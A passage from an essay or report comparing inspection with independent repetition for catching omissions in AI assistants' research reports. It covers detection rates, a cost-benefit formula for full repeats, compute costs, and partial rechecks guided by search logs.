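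The inspectors did worst when an answer was consistent but not the only reasonable one, missing 16 of 28 faults of this kind. A reader of a sound argument has no particular reason to look for a different one, which a person working from scratch may find.

The inspectors found most cases of missing evidence, but these seem to have been gaps in the support for a stated conclusion, which a careful reader can see. A reader can't tell from the argument that nobody opened a particular letter.

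The comparison also favours repetition because all 133 faults were ones that repetition had already caught, so the experiment can't show what inspection catches and repetition misses. A smaller test avoids part of this problem. The team had a model write 50 questions and answers in one go. They then reviewed the answers against the full source files and had another agent answer the questions independently. The review found 12 of the 16 faulty answers, and only the repetition exposed the other four. Four of the 16 faulty answers left out something important that was in the sources.

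Repeating the analysis also fails to reveal omissions if the second attempt starts from material that has already been selected. In one VADE banking task, the second agent correctly reproduced the answer from the passages it received, but another document that the question allowed supported a different answer. Likewise, an agent that reanalysed only the 40 documents cited in the report on the manufacturer would agree that the company looked sound. To test for omissions, the second attempt has to start from the 5,000 documents, without seeing the first report.

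### When is a full repeat worth its cost?

Let p be the chance that a report still has a material omission after the cheaper checks, d the chance that a repeat would find it, L the loss that finding it would avoid, and C the cost of the repeat. On average, the repeat is worthwhile if

p × d × L > C

Suppose the buyer of the manufacturer puts p at 10%, d at 40% and L at $10 million. The repeat is then worth up to $400,000, which should easily pay for a second assistant and lawyers to examine the differences. With the same chances, a repeat is worth $20 for a summary of trade news where an omission would cost $500.

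The buyer can raise d by making the second search different from the first. If the same assistant repeats its search with the same tools, it would tend to miss the same documents, so d might be only 5% and the repeat would be worth only $50,000. Cochrane requires reviewers to rerun their searches if the last ones are more than 12 months old at publication. That catches new studies, but the same search strings will still miss the older studies they missed before.

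Having an AI repeat the work can also take a lot of compute. VADE used a median of 24.4 million tokens per finished question. Building the evidence, repeating the analysis and reviewing the result together took 34% of that, more than finding and selecting the topics (28%). The inspectors had the same budget as the agents that repeated the work, so inspecting the work instead of repeating it may not save much.

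A log can let the buyer repeat only part of the search. If it shows that the assistant never reached the archive, the buyer can search just the archive. If the queries look good but the rejections look hasty, a second assistant can rescreen the 1,100 rejected documents, much as Cochrane has two people screen every study without having two teams write the review. A full repeat makes most sense when there is no trustworthy log, or when the decision is hard to reverse and an omission might be discovered only afterwards. The hexamethonium study met both conditions. A second search that began with old textbooks and indexes instead of PubMed would probably have taken a librarian a few days.
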